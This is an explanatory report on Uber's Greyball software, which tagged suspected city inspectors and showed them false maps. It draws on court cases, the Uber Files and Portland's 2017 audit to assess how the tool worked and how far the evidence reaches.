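# Uber's Greyball: Software That Recognized Inspectors and Showed Them a False App

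## How Uber entered cities and how inspectors tried to catch it

Uber, the San Francisco ride-hailing company, used a software tool called Greyball to tag the accounts of selected people, including city inspectors and police officers. Its app then showed them fake cars or no cars and refused them rides. The New York Times revealed the tool on March 3, 2017. Greyball became notorious because Uber had used its own app to keep regulators from checking how the service operated in their cities.

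### UberX and the licensed trades

Uber's first services in Boston used licensed livery cars and taxis. UberBLACK, which began there in October 2011, let customers book a livery car, meaning a chauffeured car licensed for prearranged trips. UberTAXI followed in the fall of 2012 and sent ordinary licensed taxis. In February 2013, Uber added a cheaper livery service called UberX, and on June 4, 2013, it opened UberX to private cars. According to Judge Nathaniel Gorton (2019) in *Malden Transportation, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, a suit by Boston taxi owners, the new drivers needed a personal driver's license, their own car and a valid plate. They did not need a taxi or livery license, or a medallion, the permit that every Boston taxi must carry. Uber's umbrella commercial insurance covered them while they had a rider in the car.

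The savings were large. The taxi owners put the cost of leasing a medallion at about $26,000 a year, plus radio dispatch fees of $20 to $88 a week and about $3,600 to equip the car. Uber expected its drivers to earn 30 percent more than comparable taxi drivers, and by October 2013 it was advertising UberX rides as 30 percent cheaper than taxis. Taxi fares were fixed, but Uber set its own and raised them when demand exceeded the supply of drivers, a practice known as surge pricing.

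Uber and the taxi and hire-car drivers who sued it in Australia give different dates for the start of UberX. Uber's *Second Further Amended Defence* (2023) puts it at about July 2012, in parts of the United States. The drivers' *Fourth Further Amended Statement of Claim* (2023), filed by the law firm Maurice Blackburn, puts it at April 2013. The dates may differ because, in Boston at least, Uber used the name for licensed cars before it used it for private ones. The private cars brought Uber into conflict with inspectors.

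Cities raised much the same legal objection, that carrying passengers for pay required a license UberX drivers did not have. Boston's ordinance barred anyone from offering a private vehicle for hire unless the police commissioner had licensed both driver and vehicle. Officials in Portland, Oregon, also said that Uber did not guarantee commercial insurance for its drivers, rides for disabled customers or a set schedule of fares, according to Willamette Week's *Drivers, Wanted* (December 2014). Portland sued Uber that month, and Mayor Charlie Hales named public safety as the main concern and fairness to taxis as another, according to *US city of Portland sues Uber* (2014).

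Uber answered that it only matched drivers with riders and so broke no rule itself. In some places it was unclear how the law applied. The captain who commanded Boston's taxi police from January 2013 to May 2014 told his officers to leave ridesharing cars alone unless they picked up people hailing from the curb, and a consultant concluded in an October 2013 report for the city that such companies had no regulator. Australia was a clearer case. Banco Chambers (2025), whose barristers represented Uber, acknowledges that Uber launched there in 2014, before the states legalized ridesharing between 2015 and 2017, and that Uber admitted its drivers at first worked without accreditation or licenses.

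### Launching before permission

Uber published its policy on unlicensed ridesharing on April 12, 2013, in a white paper under the name of Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive. Two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, were already using private cars, and regulators in most cities had not stopped them. Uber's *Principled Innovation* (2013) called this one-sided competition and set a rule for when Uber would join. If a competitor had operated for 30 days "without direct enforcement against transportation providers", Uber would treat that as "tacit approval" and launch. Both Gorton and The Next Web's *Uber stands up to resistant ridesharing regulators* (2013) give the wording as "aggressively roll out", but another copy of the paper omits "aggressively". If there had been clear and consistent enforcement within the 30 days, Uber would stay out. Uber also promised insurance of at least $1 million per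 incident and background checks stricter than any local requirement.

Thirty days is a short time for a city government to act. Portland later took about four months to go from a task force to trial rules, and that was quick. The white paper described the rivals' strategy as a bet that regulators could not act before the new services had a critical mass of customers. Uber's rule let it benefit from the same delay. Under that rule, only enforcement against drivers counted as a refusal, whatever officials said.

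Uber followed this policy in Boston, though its managers held to it loosely. Sidecar had started there in March 2013 and Lyft in May. Michael Pao, Uber's Boston manager when Sidecar launched, told executives that the city ordinance prohibited private cars from picking up passengers for hire. Just before Uber's launch, Pao wrote that it would be the company's first "without formal or tacit approval", although Sidecar had been running for more than 30 days. On May 30 Uber's head of public policy wrote to the mayor's chief of staff, spoke with him by phone, and told colleagues that the answer was "just launch." Uber launched five days later. The chief of staff did not testify, but Gorton found that the city's conduct before and after the talks supported Uber's understanding of them.

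Elsewhere Uber took a bolder approach than the rule. In a January 2014 message, Austin Geidt, then Uber's head of global expansion, described Kalanick's view that Uber no longer needed proof that a market was green, because "It's green until they prove it's red." The line appears in a 2025 Australian judgment, which *Insurance News* covered in *Conspiracy claim rejected after Uber flattened rival*. Uber admitted in the Australian case that from about November 2013 its internal guidance told employees to review the applicable rules before bringing UberX to a new jurisdiction. It also argued that the white paper had concerned only places where it faced ridesharing competitors. On that reading, the paper did not cover cities where Uber came first.

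Portland turned Uber away in 2013, but Uber launched there without permits on December 5, 2014. The city's regulators had expected this. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), bureau officials watched in 2012 and 2013 as ride-hailing companies routinely entered new markets without the consent of local regulators.

### How a sting worked

UberX drivers used private cars with ordinary plates, so inspectors could not easily spot them on the street as they could taxis. City officers therefore posed as riders and ordered cars through the app, the practical way to find drivers at work.

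The officer first needed an account. According to Uber's Australian pleading, a rider signed up by filling in an application, giving a credit card or other means of payment and accepting the company's terms. Bryan Hockaday, a policy adviser to the Portland commissioner in charge of transportation, complained that the app would not accept a false name, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

With the account open, the officer saw a map of nearby cars, confirmed a pickup address and pressed a button to request a ride. The app sent the request to the closest driver and, if that driver declined, to others until one accepted. The screen identified the driver only after that, showing the driver's name, photograph and star rating, the car's make, model and plate, and options to cancel, call or text.

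Then the officer waited for the car. In Portland in December 2014, no UberX driver had a permit, so officers could write up a violation as soon as the car pulled in. Identifying the drivers was hard. Frank Dufay, who managed Portland's for-hire transportation program, told Willamette Week that the app gave the city only a first name and a license plate. By mid-December, officials had identified three drivers. After the city legalized the service in 2015, officers would take a short ride, watch the driving, and then check the driver's papers and the vehicle.

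The last step was to penalize Uber and its drivers. After ten days, Portland had sent Uber eight fines totaling $67,750, starting at $1,500 and rising to $10,000 per violation. It had given the three drivers warnings but towed no cars, because a city attorney advised that a 2005 federal appeals ruling allowed impoundment only if the vehicle itself threatened public safety. Nevada had been stricter that fall, impounding nearly 50 vehicles before a judge's order halted Uber there.

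Every step of this procedure before the car arrived ran through Uber's systems. Uber had the officer's name, payment details and location before any driver learned of the request. The officer had no source of information besides the app. If the map showed no cars, he could not tell whether any were nearby, and if a ride was canceled, he could not tell whether the driver or Uber had canceled it. The method worked only as long as Uber treated inspectors like other users.

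Minutes after Uber launched in Portland, city officers tried to book rides and failed, and heavy demand seemed to be the reason. Two drivers canceled on Erich England, a code enforcement officer who had requested a six-block trip, and he supposed drivers wanted longer fares. Drivers were also screening passengers by eye. One told a Digital Trends reporter that he had driven past first to see where the reporter was coming from and who was standing nearby. Hockaday, who could not get a car outside a downtown hotel, said, "I think they've blocked me and Frank," but he had no way to prove it. Willamette Week (2017) later wrote that the evasion was obvious to inspectors in 2014, but that the mechanism stayed hidden until newspapers revealed it in 2017.

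Greyball used signals such as card numbers and the places where people opened the app to identify inspectors. A completed sting could also expose them, because it left a record of the trip. Uber admitted in Australia that its local company used trip data to identify trips taken by suspected enforcement officers.

An officer could walk up to a car without using the app where drivers gathered to wait for fares, as they later did in a holding lot at Portland's airport, but ordinary streets had no such gathering place.

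### Who paid the penalties

Tickets were supposed to deter UberX drivers. The driver who spoke to Digital Trends faced a ticket of at least $2,250, the loss of his car and possibly a night in jail. But Uber took on the cost itself. Its general manager Brooke Steger said that if the city fined a Portland driver or impounded the car, "we would stand behind that driver 100 percent."

In Boston, where the ordinance carried fines of $500, Uber reimbursed drivers for tickets on prearranged rides but not on street hails. It logged the citations in a spreadsheet for its lawyers and told drivers that the officers were misinformed about its insurance. Gorton found that Uber reimbursed drivers to retain them and spare them the trouble of appeals, not to undermine law enforcement.

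The Australian pleading describes a similar arrangement in four states. Uber companies sometimes arranged payment of drivers' fines, in some cases through an outside law firm, and admitted that they had made it known in all four states that they would pay. Uber maintained that the authorities had not lawfully issued the notices. It also denied the plaintiffs' allegation that it supported drivers to maintain supply, a denial that seems at odds with the finding in Boston.

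The payments moved the cost of enforcement from the driver to Uber. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber generally covered such costs and that each impounded vehicle or ticket meant thousands of dollars in lost business. Turning away an inspector's request cost Uber one fare. Enough stings could still hurt Uber, but each one began with a ride request that Uber could refuse.

### Timeline

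- April 12, 2013: Uber publishes its "tacit approval" policy.
- June 4, 2013: Uber launches UberX with private cars in Boston.
- 2014: UberX begins in Australia, before any state there has legalized it.
- December 5, 2014: Uber launches in Portland without permits.
- December 8, 2014: Portland officials announce a lawsuit against Uber.
- December 21, 2014: Uber suspends its Portland service.
- April 24, 2015: Uber returns to Portland with a permit and, by its own records, has removed the Greyball tags there.
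- March 3, 2017: The New York Times reveals Greyball.
- March 8, 2017: Uber says it will stop using Greyball against officials, as Fortune (2017) reports.
- April 28, 2017: Portland's transportation bureau completes its audit.
- May 5, 2017: A Portland commissioner backs the Justice Department's criminal investigation, in the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Portland City Council intending to subpoena Uber next week* (2017).
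- September 14, 2017: Portland announces its findings and imposes no fines, according to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017).
- September 2017: Transport for London announces that it will not renew Uber's license.
- September 6, 2019: A federal judge finds Uber not liable to the Boston taxi owners.
- March 18, 2024: Uber's proposed A$272 million settlement with Australian taxi and hire-car drivers becomes public, in a report by The New Daily (2024).
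- December 2, 2024: The court approves that settlement, in the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc and Others* (2024).
- August 25, 2025: The same court rejects a rival app's conspiracy claim against Uber, as the law firm Robinson Gill recounts.

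## What insiders and leaked documents show about how Greyball worked

Most of what outsiders know about how Greyball worked comes from four current and former Uber employees who described the tool to the reporter Mike Isaac and gave him documents. Isaac reported their account in The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017). All four spoke anonymously because Uber kept the tool confidential and they feared retaliation. In July 2022 a much larger leak, the Uber Files, added emails and messages that managers had written while using or planning to use the tool.

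Greyball was part of a program called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of ...", which Uber used to look for people it thought were misusing or targeting its service. According to the four employees, VTOS began as early as 2014, and Uber was still running it in March 2017, mostly outside the United States.

### How Uber picked out inspectors

When Uber entered a city, it appointed a general manager whose job included spotting enforcement officers among the people signing up. The manager had to identify them using information from the app and their accounts.

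One clue was location. Uber drew a geofence, a boundary on a map, around government offices and watched for people nearby who kept opening and closing the app. Employees called this "eyeballing". Unlike a customer, who usually opens the app to get a ride, an officer preparing a sting might check the map many times without ordering one.

Uber also checked whether a user's payment card was tied directly to an institution such as a police credit union. For large stings, officials sometimes bought dozens of cellphones to open a new account on each. To identify these phones, Uber employees went to local electronics stores and looked up the device numbers of the cheapest models, reasoning that a city on a tight budget would buy those.

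VTOS had at least a dozen or so such signals, and the Times described only these few. If employees were still unsure who a user was, they searched social media and other information online. In the prologue to *Super Pumped* (2019), his book about Uber, Isaac wrote that Uber's security staff spied on government officials and sometimes followed them home. That is a more serious charge than anything in the 2017 article, and the prologue gives no example of it.

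All the clues fit many people who have nothing to do with enforcement. Clerks and reporters open apps near city hall, and anyone short of money may buy a cheap phone.

### Why Uber combined signals

Suppose 20 of a city's 50,000 app users are inspectors. One signal, such as repeatedly opening the app near a government building, flags 90 percent of inspectors and only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 18 inspectors but also about 500 ordinary riders, because ordinary riders far outnumber inspectors.

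In this example, a second signal, independent of the first, flags 80 percent of inspectors and 1 percent of others. Uber tags only the people whom both signals flag.

| Hypothetical group | Inspectors | Ordinary riders | Inspectors as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 20 | 49,980 | 0.04% |
| Flagged by the first signal | 18 | about 500 | about 3.5% |
| Flagged by both signals | about 14 | about 5 | about 74% |

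The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The odds that a given user is an inspector start at 1 to 2,499. The first signal is 90 times as common among inspectors as among other people, so it multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 28. The second multiplies them by 80, to nearly 3 to 1.

The second signal also makes the manual search practical, because someone can look up 19 people on social media in an afternoon, but not 518. However, requiring both signals misses about six of the 20 inspectors, which is one reason to keep a dozen signals and not require any particular pair.

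Even in this favorable case, about a quarter of the people tagged are ordinary riders, and real signals are unlikely to be independent. For example, a records clerk at police headquarters might open the app there every evening and also pay with a card from the police credit union. If the second signal flagged 20 percent of the ordinary riders already flagged by the first, about 100 of them would be tagged along with the 14 inspectors, so only about one in eight tagged people would be an inspector.

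The Times gave no error rates for the signals Uber actually used. Uber had a financial reason to tolerate mistakes, because a lost fare cost less than a ticket or an impounded car. A rider flagged by mistake could be left without a way home, and probably never learned why.

### What a tagged user saw

Once employees decided that a user had links to law enforcement, they tagged the account with a short piece of code that read "Greyball" followed by a string of numbers. Because the tag was tied to the account, an officer could in principle avoid it by opening a new account, which explains Uber's efforts to deal with cheap phones.

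When a tagged person tried to order a car, Uber could fill the map with ghost cars, which matched no real vehicles, or show that no cars were available. When a driver picked up a tagged officer anyway, Uber occasionally called the driver with instructions to end the ride.

Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, then Uber's regional manager for Western Europe, thought greyballing users was better than banning them because a greyballed user was "likely to think that there's just no supply out there". He wrote this in an October 2014 email from the Uber Files, quoted in a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. A banned inspector knows that Uber has found him and can try again under another name, while one who sees an empty map may report only that few drivers are working.

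The Times presented the failed sting by Erich England, the Portland code enforcement officer, as a use of Greyball caught on video, but the link to Greyball rests more on the four employees' account than on anything visible in the footage. In Isaac's later telling, the app showed a driver accepting England's request from five minutes away, then canceling and driving past, though England never saw a car go by. A ghost car would look like that on the screen, but so might a real driver who turned off a block earlier. The Times also wrote that drivers whom the officers managed to hail had quickly canceled, without explaining how a request from a tagged account had reached a driver. Uber may have phoned those drivers, or they may have canceled for reasons of their own.

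The researcher Alex Rosenblat reported in July 2015 that Uber's passenger app showed phantom cars, which Uber flatly denied. Rosenblat's *Uberland* (2018), written after the Times report, presents the phantom cars as an early sign of Greyball. The connection is plausible, and the earlier denial now looks bad for Uber, but linking any one false car to Greyball would require evidence that the viewer's account had a tag.

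### From protecting drivers to avoiding the police

Uber employees told the Times that the practices grew partly out of efforts to keep drivers safe. In France, India and Kenya, taxi companies and their workers had attacked new Uber drivers. Uber first used greyballing there and in other contested markets to scramble the positions of UberX cars so that competitors could not find them. Uber said in 2017 that this was still the tool's main use.

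A former executive gave the Post a somewhat different history, in which Uber built Greyball to limit scammers' access to the app and sometimes used it against violent opponents who were hunting drivers. The Times and the Post agree that Uber targeted officials later, but differ on the first targets and on who made the change. The Times credited engineers who noticed that the same methods would work on law enforcement, while former employees told the Post that operations executives took control of the program and redeployed it against the government.

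Redirecting Greyball from attackers to inspectors needed little new engineering, since a false map hides a driver from both equally well. The tool's purpose depended on which accounts Uber tagged, so it could not be determined from the false map's code alone. Employees described signals for tagging, such as police credit union cards, that point to officials.

After testing the tool, Uber's engineers wrote a playbook of tactics and sent it to general managers in more than a dozen countries on five continents. The Uber Files appear to support this. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinated reporting on the leak, Gore-Coty, a regional manager, told staff in 2014 that Uber had compiled its tactics "to fight enforcement" in a "very good playbook". It is unclear whether this was the same document, and Gore-Coty did not answer ICIJ's questions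 about it.

At least 50 people inside Uber knew about Greyball, including Ryan Graves, the senior vice president of global operations and a board member. The legal team under Salle Yoo, the general counsel, had approved the tool. Neither Graves nor Yoo responded to the Times. The article did not specify whether the lawyers had approved using Greyball on inspectors or only to hide drivers from attackers. Some of the employees who knew how Uber was using it doubted that this was ethical or legal. The outside lawyers whom the Times consulted were also unsure whether it was legal.

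The Times reported that Uber had used these methods to evade the authorities in Boston, Paris, Las Vegas, Australia, China and South Korea, but it described an incident only in Portland. The first two versions of the article, under the headline *How Uber Used Secret Greyball Tool to Deceive Authorities Worldwide* (2017), also listed Italy and put the number of people who knew at "at least 50 to 60". By the third version, the Times had removed Italy and cut the number to at least 50, without explaining either change in the text. The Post later reported that Uber executives had discussed using Greyball to avoid detection in Italy, among other countries. That makes the original listing understandable, but it doesn't show that Uber used Greyball there.

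### What the Uber Files added

The Uber Files consist of more than 124,000 records from 2013 to 2017, including 83,000 emails and other communications. Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, leaked them to the Guardian, which shared them with ICIJ and 42 other media partners. Most of the records concern lobbying and other matters, but those on Greyball are valuable because they give dates and names and extend the story well beyond the places in the Times report.

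ICIJ reported that Uber showed suspected officials a false app in the Netherlands, Belgium, Russia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Spain and other countries. The Post also found references to Greyball in Germany. Staff sometimes called the false version "Fake View". Uber used it in Europe for UberPop, a low-cost service with unlicensed drivers, according to Leiden University's *Bart Custers on BBC News about Uber's Greyballing* (2022).

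The clearest case involves an official in Munich who rode with several Uber drivers in 2014. Uber expected those drivers to receive stern letters accusing them of carrying passengers without the necessary paperwork, and it tried to stop the official from catching any more. "He drove with 4 other drivers before we were able to Greyball/ban," the operations manager Cornelius Schmahl wrote that September. Uber already knew this person was an official, so it didn't have to guess from a phone or a credit card. Even so, he got four more rides before Uber acted, which shows that the system could be slow.

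In the Times account, a geofence helped Uber decide whom to tag. The Post, drawing on the leak, reported that employees could also draw a geofence around a police station so that everyone in or near the building saw the false app. Uber didn't need to identify anyone to do this, and it would have shown the false app to crime victims and visiting lawyers as well as the police.

It is uncertain whether Uber blacked out its app around police stations in Denmark or only considered doing so. When Danish transport authorities opened an investigation in January 2015, an internal email proposed "Blackout geofences around main police stations." ICIJ's main report says staff discussed the idea, and explains that people inside such a zone could not use the app unless an Uber employee cleared them. ICIJ's shorter guide to the leak says Uber carried out the blackouts. The email is only a proposal, so it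 supports the main report's more cautious account.

In the same month, Uber faced a crackdown in Brussels, where the authorities had hired companies to recruit "mystery shoppers", members of the public who would order rides so that officials could impound the cars on arrival. These people had no police credit union cards and no reason to linger near a government office, so the kinds of signals the Times described would have been little use against them. Uber, which had received a tip about the operation, took cruder measures. It blocked newly registered users from ordering cars and used geofencing to screen requests in the area of the crackdown. If a request looked suspicious, employees were to advise drivers to circle around or claim they were stuck in traffic.

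The Post wrote that Uber employees also signed up as mystery shoppers to disrupt the operation, while ICIJ wrote only that Uber discussed having staff sign up under false names, hoping to learn when the next sting was coming. Blocking every new user was bound to turn away real customers, and in far greater proportion than in the hypothetical city above, but Uber evidently thought that worth it for the length of a crackdown.

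### The kill switch was a separate tool

The Uber Files also drew attention to Uber's "kill switch", code-named Ripley, which cut off the computers in its offices when officials raided them. Greyball was a separate tool that changed what a tagged person saw in the passenger app and had nothing to do with office computers. Some accounts confuse the two. The Lever, a news site, wrote that Uber used Greyball to make company computers go dark during a raid.

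Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber’s Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018) revealed the kill switch four years before the leak. Its main example was a May 2015 raid in Montreal by about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority, who had a warrant. Managers had been trained to page a number in San Francisco, and staff there quickly logged off every computer in the Montreal office. The day the article appeared, Uber confirmed that it had owned such a tool, which could also lock smartphones and change passwords, but said it no longer used it, according to *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018).

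Bloomberg dated the tool's use from the spring of 2015. The leaked emails show it was used earlier, during a Paris raid in November 2014, when the Uber lawyer Zac de Kievit wrote "Please kill access now" and staff cut the connection 13 minutes later. They also show that Kalanick personally ordered a subordinate to hit the switch during a raid in Amsterdam in April 2015. Drawing on the leak and earlier reporting, the Post found that Uber had discussed or used the tool more than a dozen times in at least six countries. Kalanick's spokeswoman said the system protected customers' privacy and deleted nothing.

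Greyball was harder for officials to notice than the tool that cut off access to Uber's computers. Investigators who watched two dozen screens go black knew that somebody had cut them off and could go back to a judge, while inspectors using Greyball's false app got no similar sign that they were being blocked. In at least one case, Uber handed over records after investigators returned with a second warrant.

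### How far the evidence goes

The Times did not say what jobs its four sources had held or which of them had worked with Greyball directly, so readers cannot judge how much each could have known. People who fear retaliation have good reason to stay anonymous, and they may also have grievances. But Uber confirmed the central point in its reply to the article, acknowledging that it refused rides to opponents who colluded with officials on stings. The 2014 emails also support the sources' account, because Gore-Coty and Schmahl were writing to colleagues about work in progress, years before Greyball became a scandal, and had little reason to invent an interest in evading officials.

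Together, the testimony and the emails establish that Uber built the tool and that managers in several countries meant to use it on officials. They are less reliable evidence of what happened in any particular place. Even Schmahl's message, the most specific, does not show whether Uber greyballed the Munich official or banned him.

The leaked record is also incomplete, because MacGann could leak only what he had and journalists then chose which messages to publish. He worked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so a country's absence from the coverage is weak evidence that Uber didn't use Greyball there. Kalanick's spokeswoman questioned whether many of the documents were authentic and complained that ICIJ had refused to let Kalanick's side review them. Uber, by contrast, said that it would make no excuses for past behavior and that it had not used Greyball since 2017.

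Neither the employees nor the published emails give the number of accounts Uber tagged or the share that belonged to officials. Only Uber's records could provide those figures, and Portland sought the records for its own city.

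## What Portland's audit found and what it could not show

City officers in Portland encountered Greyball in December 2014, when they spent two weeks trying to order Uber cars. One of them described the failed attempts under oath. After The New York Times revealed the tool more than two years later, the Portland Bureau of Transportation (PBOT) reviewed those two weeks and the two years of inspections that followed. Its audit of April 28, 2017 gives the number of accounts Uber tagged in the city. Neither the Times's sources nor the published Uber Files give that number for any place.

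### Two weeks in December 2014

Uber opened in Portland at 5 p.m. on Friday, December 5, without permits. Steve Novick, the city commissioner then in charge of transportation, sent two code enforcement officers and an aide to wait outside a downtown hotel, according to The Herald's *Uber launches in Portland without city OK*.

A regulatory specialist at PBOT described a longer run of failures in a sworn affidavit. Between 5:15 and 5:45 that evening, the specialist booked four cars at a concert hall on the same downtown street, and all four bookings were canceled. PBOT does not name the specialist but notes that the Times later featured the affidavit. This suggests the specialist was Erich England, the officer in the Times's account, but The Herald reported two cancellations for England, not four. He may have kept trying after he spoke to the press, or the affidavit may be a colleague's.

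On the Monday, Portland ordered Uber to stop. A few hours later, the city sued, asking a county court to declare the service unlawful and halt it. Uber moved the case to federal court the next day. The city then asked for an emergency order against Uber and filed the affidavit to support its request.

The first ruling concerned only which court should hear the case. A federal court could take it if more than $75,000 was at stake, and Uber's regional manager stated that an injunction would cost the company more than that. The city offered no evidence to contradict her, so the federal judge Michael Simon kept the case on December 15. He wrote in *City of Portland v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2014) that whether Uber's activity was illegal was "a question reserved for the merits". He set a hearing for December 23.

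A deal between the two sides made the hearing unnecessary. On the morning of December 19, Lorenzetti (2014) reported in *Uber drives out of Portland (for now)* that Uber had agreed to suspend its service for three months while the city rewrote its rules. The service stopped at 11:59 p.m. on December 21. No judge had decided whether it was legal or looked into why the officers' bookings had failed.

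Some of their bookings had succeeded, though. The city documented Uber drivers during the first weekend, according to GeekWire (2014), and its fines against Uber in the first ten days came from rides that officers had ordered through the app. Willamette Week's *Uber Has Been Hit With $67,750 In Fines* counted 16 penalties, one for each successful order, but the paper's next article counted eight fines. Both counts may describe the same stings, because the city had begun charging $5,000 for operating without a permit and another $5,000 for lacking a taxi decal. Officers therefore got between eight and 16 cars. PBOT's audit does not explain how these orders succeeded. Perhaps the officers used accounts that Uber had not yet tagged or had never identified.

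### What Uber and Lyft told the city

Three days after the Times article appeared, Mayor Ted Wheeler and Commissioner Dan Saltzman, who was in charge of transportation by 2017, announced an investigation. Willamette Week reported that Wheeler said he had no confirmation that Uber had stopped greyballing people. Another commissioner, Nick Fish, wanted to know whether Uber had also blocked unwanted customers. In Willamette Week's *Portland City Hall, Once in Thrall to Uber, Appears Ready* (2017), he asked what would stop a company with such a tool from refusing people in poorer areas, older adults or people with disabilities. The investigation examined whether Uber had evaded inspectors and whether it had denied rides by neighborhood.

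On March 15, Wheeler and Saltzman sent Uber and Lyft four questions and eight requests for information. They also asked both companies to promise in writing never to use software to evade regulators.

Nobody had accused Lyft of anything. It replied on March 27 that it had never used software like Greyball or tried to detect and evade Portland officials, and so had no documents to hand over. It also denied ever having shown riders different versions of its interface. Taken literally, that would mean Lyft had never tested a new screen on only some customers, so it probably didn't mean the statement literally. But PBOT knew of no evidence against Lyft's denial.

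Uber was slower to respond. Its lawyers wrote on March 28 that they intended to answer, and on April 7 they sent a response that left out some of what the city had asked for. The city told them so on April 11. Uber gave its account of the 2014 tagging on April 21, a week before the audit came out, but still withheld the Greyball software and the playbook of tactics that the Times had described. Saltzman said Uber had seemed to indicate that there was no playbook. "I remain skeptical," he told Willamette Week (*Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software*, 2017).

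### The 17 tagged accounts

Uber admitted that between December 5 and December 19, 2014, it had tagged 17 rider accounts in Portland, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had denied 29 ride requests. The Portland Mercury, a local newspaper, reported that only three of the 17 account holders had been denied a ride and that 26 of the 29 requests came from a single account.

The specialist swore in the affidavit that four bookings were canceled on the first evening, which allows a rough check on these figures. Two of the three accounts had only three refusals between them, so if the specialist used one account and Uber's list includes those four bookings, that account must be the one with 26 refusals. If the list doesn't include them, either the four drivers canceled for their own reasons or Uber undercounted. PBOT could have compared Uber's list with its officers' notes and memories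 of those two weeks, but its audit doesn't mention such a comparison.

Sixteen officials out of 17 is much better than Uber could expect from signals such as card numbers and cheap phones. But officials were easy to spot in Portland because the city had announced its stings and the press had printed the names of England and two colleagues, who apparently had to use their real names in the app. The audit does not identify the seventeenth person, who could have been an ordinary rider caught by mistake or somebody helping the city.

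All these numbers come from Uber. Uber had little reason to invent evidence against itself, so its admission is strong evidence that it tagged at least 16 officials. The admission is much weaker evidence that Uber tagged no one else, because the city could not search Uber's accounts and Uber had an interest in keeping the number small. The city also had some reason to be wary of Uber's second answer because the first was incomplete.

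According to Uber's records, the Greyball tags stayed on until April 24, 2015, four months after Uber stopped carrying passengers in Portland. During those months, the tags could have affected only officials who opened the app outside the city, for example in surrounding communities where Simon said Uber was already operating.

The audit adds nothing to what the Times's sources had said about how Greyball worked. PBOT took its description of the software, and its list of other places where Uber had used it, from the Times article, so neither independently confirms the Times's reporting.

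### Hailed drivers and airport drivers

The city had its own evidence for the period after April 2015. By early March 2017, PBOT officers had carried out more than 3,500 field audits of taxis and ride-hailing cars. These included 1,460 audits of Uber drivers and 850 of Lyft drivers, according to *What We Know About Portland's Investigation Into Uber And Greyball* (Templeton, 2017), a report for Oregon's public broadcaster.

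The city's auditor had already questioned how much such inspections could show. In 2016, the auditor's staff rode along with inspectors and learned that some drivers and a taxi dispatcher had recognized officers from earlier visits. Hull Caballero, Kahn and Vuong (2016) warned in *Transportation Network Companies and Taxicabs* that PBOT had "no assurance against company-level evasion", since a company that knew an inspector's account could send one of its better drivers and cars. The warning came five months before the Times article, as the auditor's office pointed out in Portland City Auditor's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017), posted three days after the article appeared.

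PBOT tested for this kind of evasion by comparing its inspections in the city with those at the airport. When officers hailed a car in the city, Uber's software chose the driver. At the airport's holding lot, officers walked up to waiting cars, so the software could not affect whom they inspected. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors, drivers hailed in the city should have failed inspection less often than those at the airport.

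PBOT found that the two groups did not "markedly differ" in how often drivers failed or in what they failed on. It also compared the drivers' ages and lengths of service, in case the companies had picked older or more experienced people for the officers, and again found the groups alike. Lyft supplied its drivers' star ratings, the most obvious measure of a good driver. Uber, the one company known to have evaded the city's officers, said that it kept no historical record of ratings, so the city lacked this measure for Uber's drivers.

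The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* reports that 639 Uber drivers and 381 Lyft drivers had at least one violation, about 44 percent of the Uber drivers and 45 percent of the Lyft drivers in Templeton's totals. The Portland Mercury noted that most violations involved missing paperwork and that more than a quarter of the drivers could not show proof of their company's insurance. These rates count somewhat in Uber's favor, because a company that was carefully choosing drivers to impress inspectors would presumably have chosen ones who carried their documents.

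A small amount of selection could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose officers had hailed 1,000 of the 1,460 Uber drivers through the app and met the other 460 at the airport, and that the true failure rate was 44 percent in both places. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√[0.44 × 0.56 × (1/1,000 + 1/460)] ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of up to about 5.5 points 19 times out of 20. Now suppose that Uber had a stock of better drivers who failed only 30 percent of the time, and sent one of them to a tenth of the inspectors who hailed a car. The failure rate in the city would drop from 44 to 42.6 percent, and nobody could tell that from chance. Uber would have had to do this for about 40 percent of the hailed inspections before the difference stood out. PBOT's audit describes no statistical test, so its finding is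 best read as ruling out selection on a large scale.

The comparison also assumes that the two groups of drivers would have been alike without interference. But drivers who worked the airport may have expected inspections there and kept their papers in better order. If so, sending better drivers to inspectors in the city would have made the two groups look more similar, and PBOT would have taken the similarity as a sign of honesty.

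Some kinds of evasion would leave no trace in the comparison at all.

| What a company might do | What the airport comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Send its best drivers to most inspectors | Hailed drivers fail less often than airport drivers |
| Send its best drivers to a few inspectors | Probably nothing, because the gap would be too small |
| Refuse inspectors' ride requests | Nothing, because no inspection takes place |
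| Refuse riders in certain neighborhoods | Nothing, because the refusals fall on customers |
| Keep its worst drivers away from both inspectors and the airport | Nothing, because neither group includes them |

The third row describes what Uber did in 2014. When Uber refused an officer's request, the officer had no driver to inspect, so the refusal did not appear in the inspection records. If Uber had kept refusing some officers after April 2015, the airport comparison would have missed it. A count of the officers' failed requests would have been a better test, but the audit does not give one.

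A second check might have caught drivers whom the app kept away from inspectors. About once a week, PBOT asked the companies for the files of a group of drivers to see whether those drivers were eligible. PBOT describes the selection as random, but Hull Caballero and colleagues had found in 2016 that the bureau drew the names from its list of drivers already inspected on the road. Unless PBOT had changed its method by 2017, a driver whom the app never sent to an inspector would have escaped both checks.

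Wholesale blocking after April 2015 is still unlikely. Officers completed inspections month after month, and Saltzman saw no sign that they had trouble inspecting Uber. Uber also had much less reason to avoid inspectors. In 2014 an inspector who got into an Uber car found a violation every time, but in 2016, with the service now legal, he usually found at most a missing document. The city's new rules also expressly forbade blocking officials, and a company caught doing it could lose its permit.

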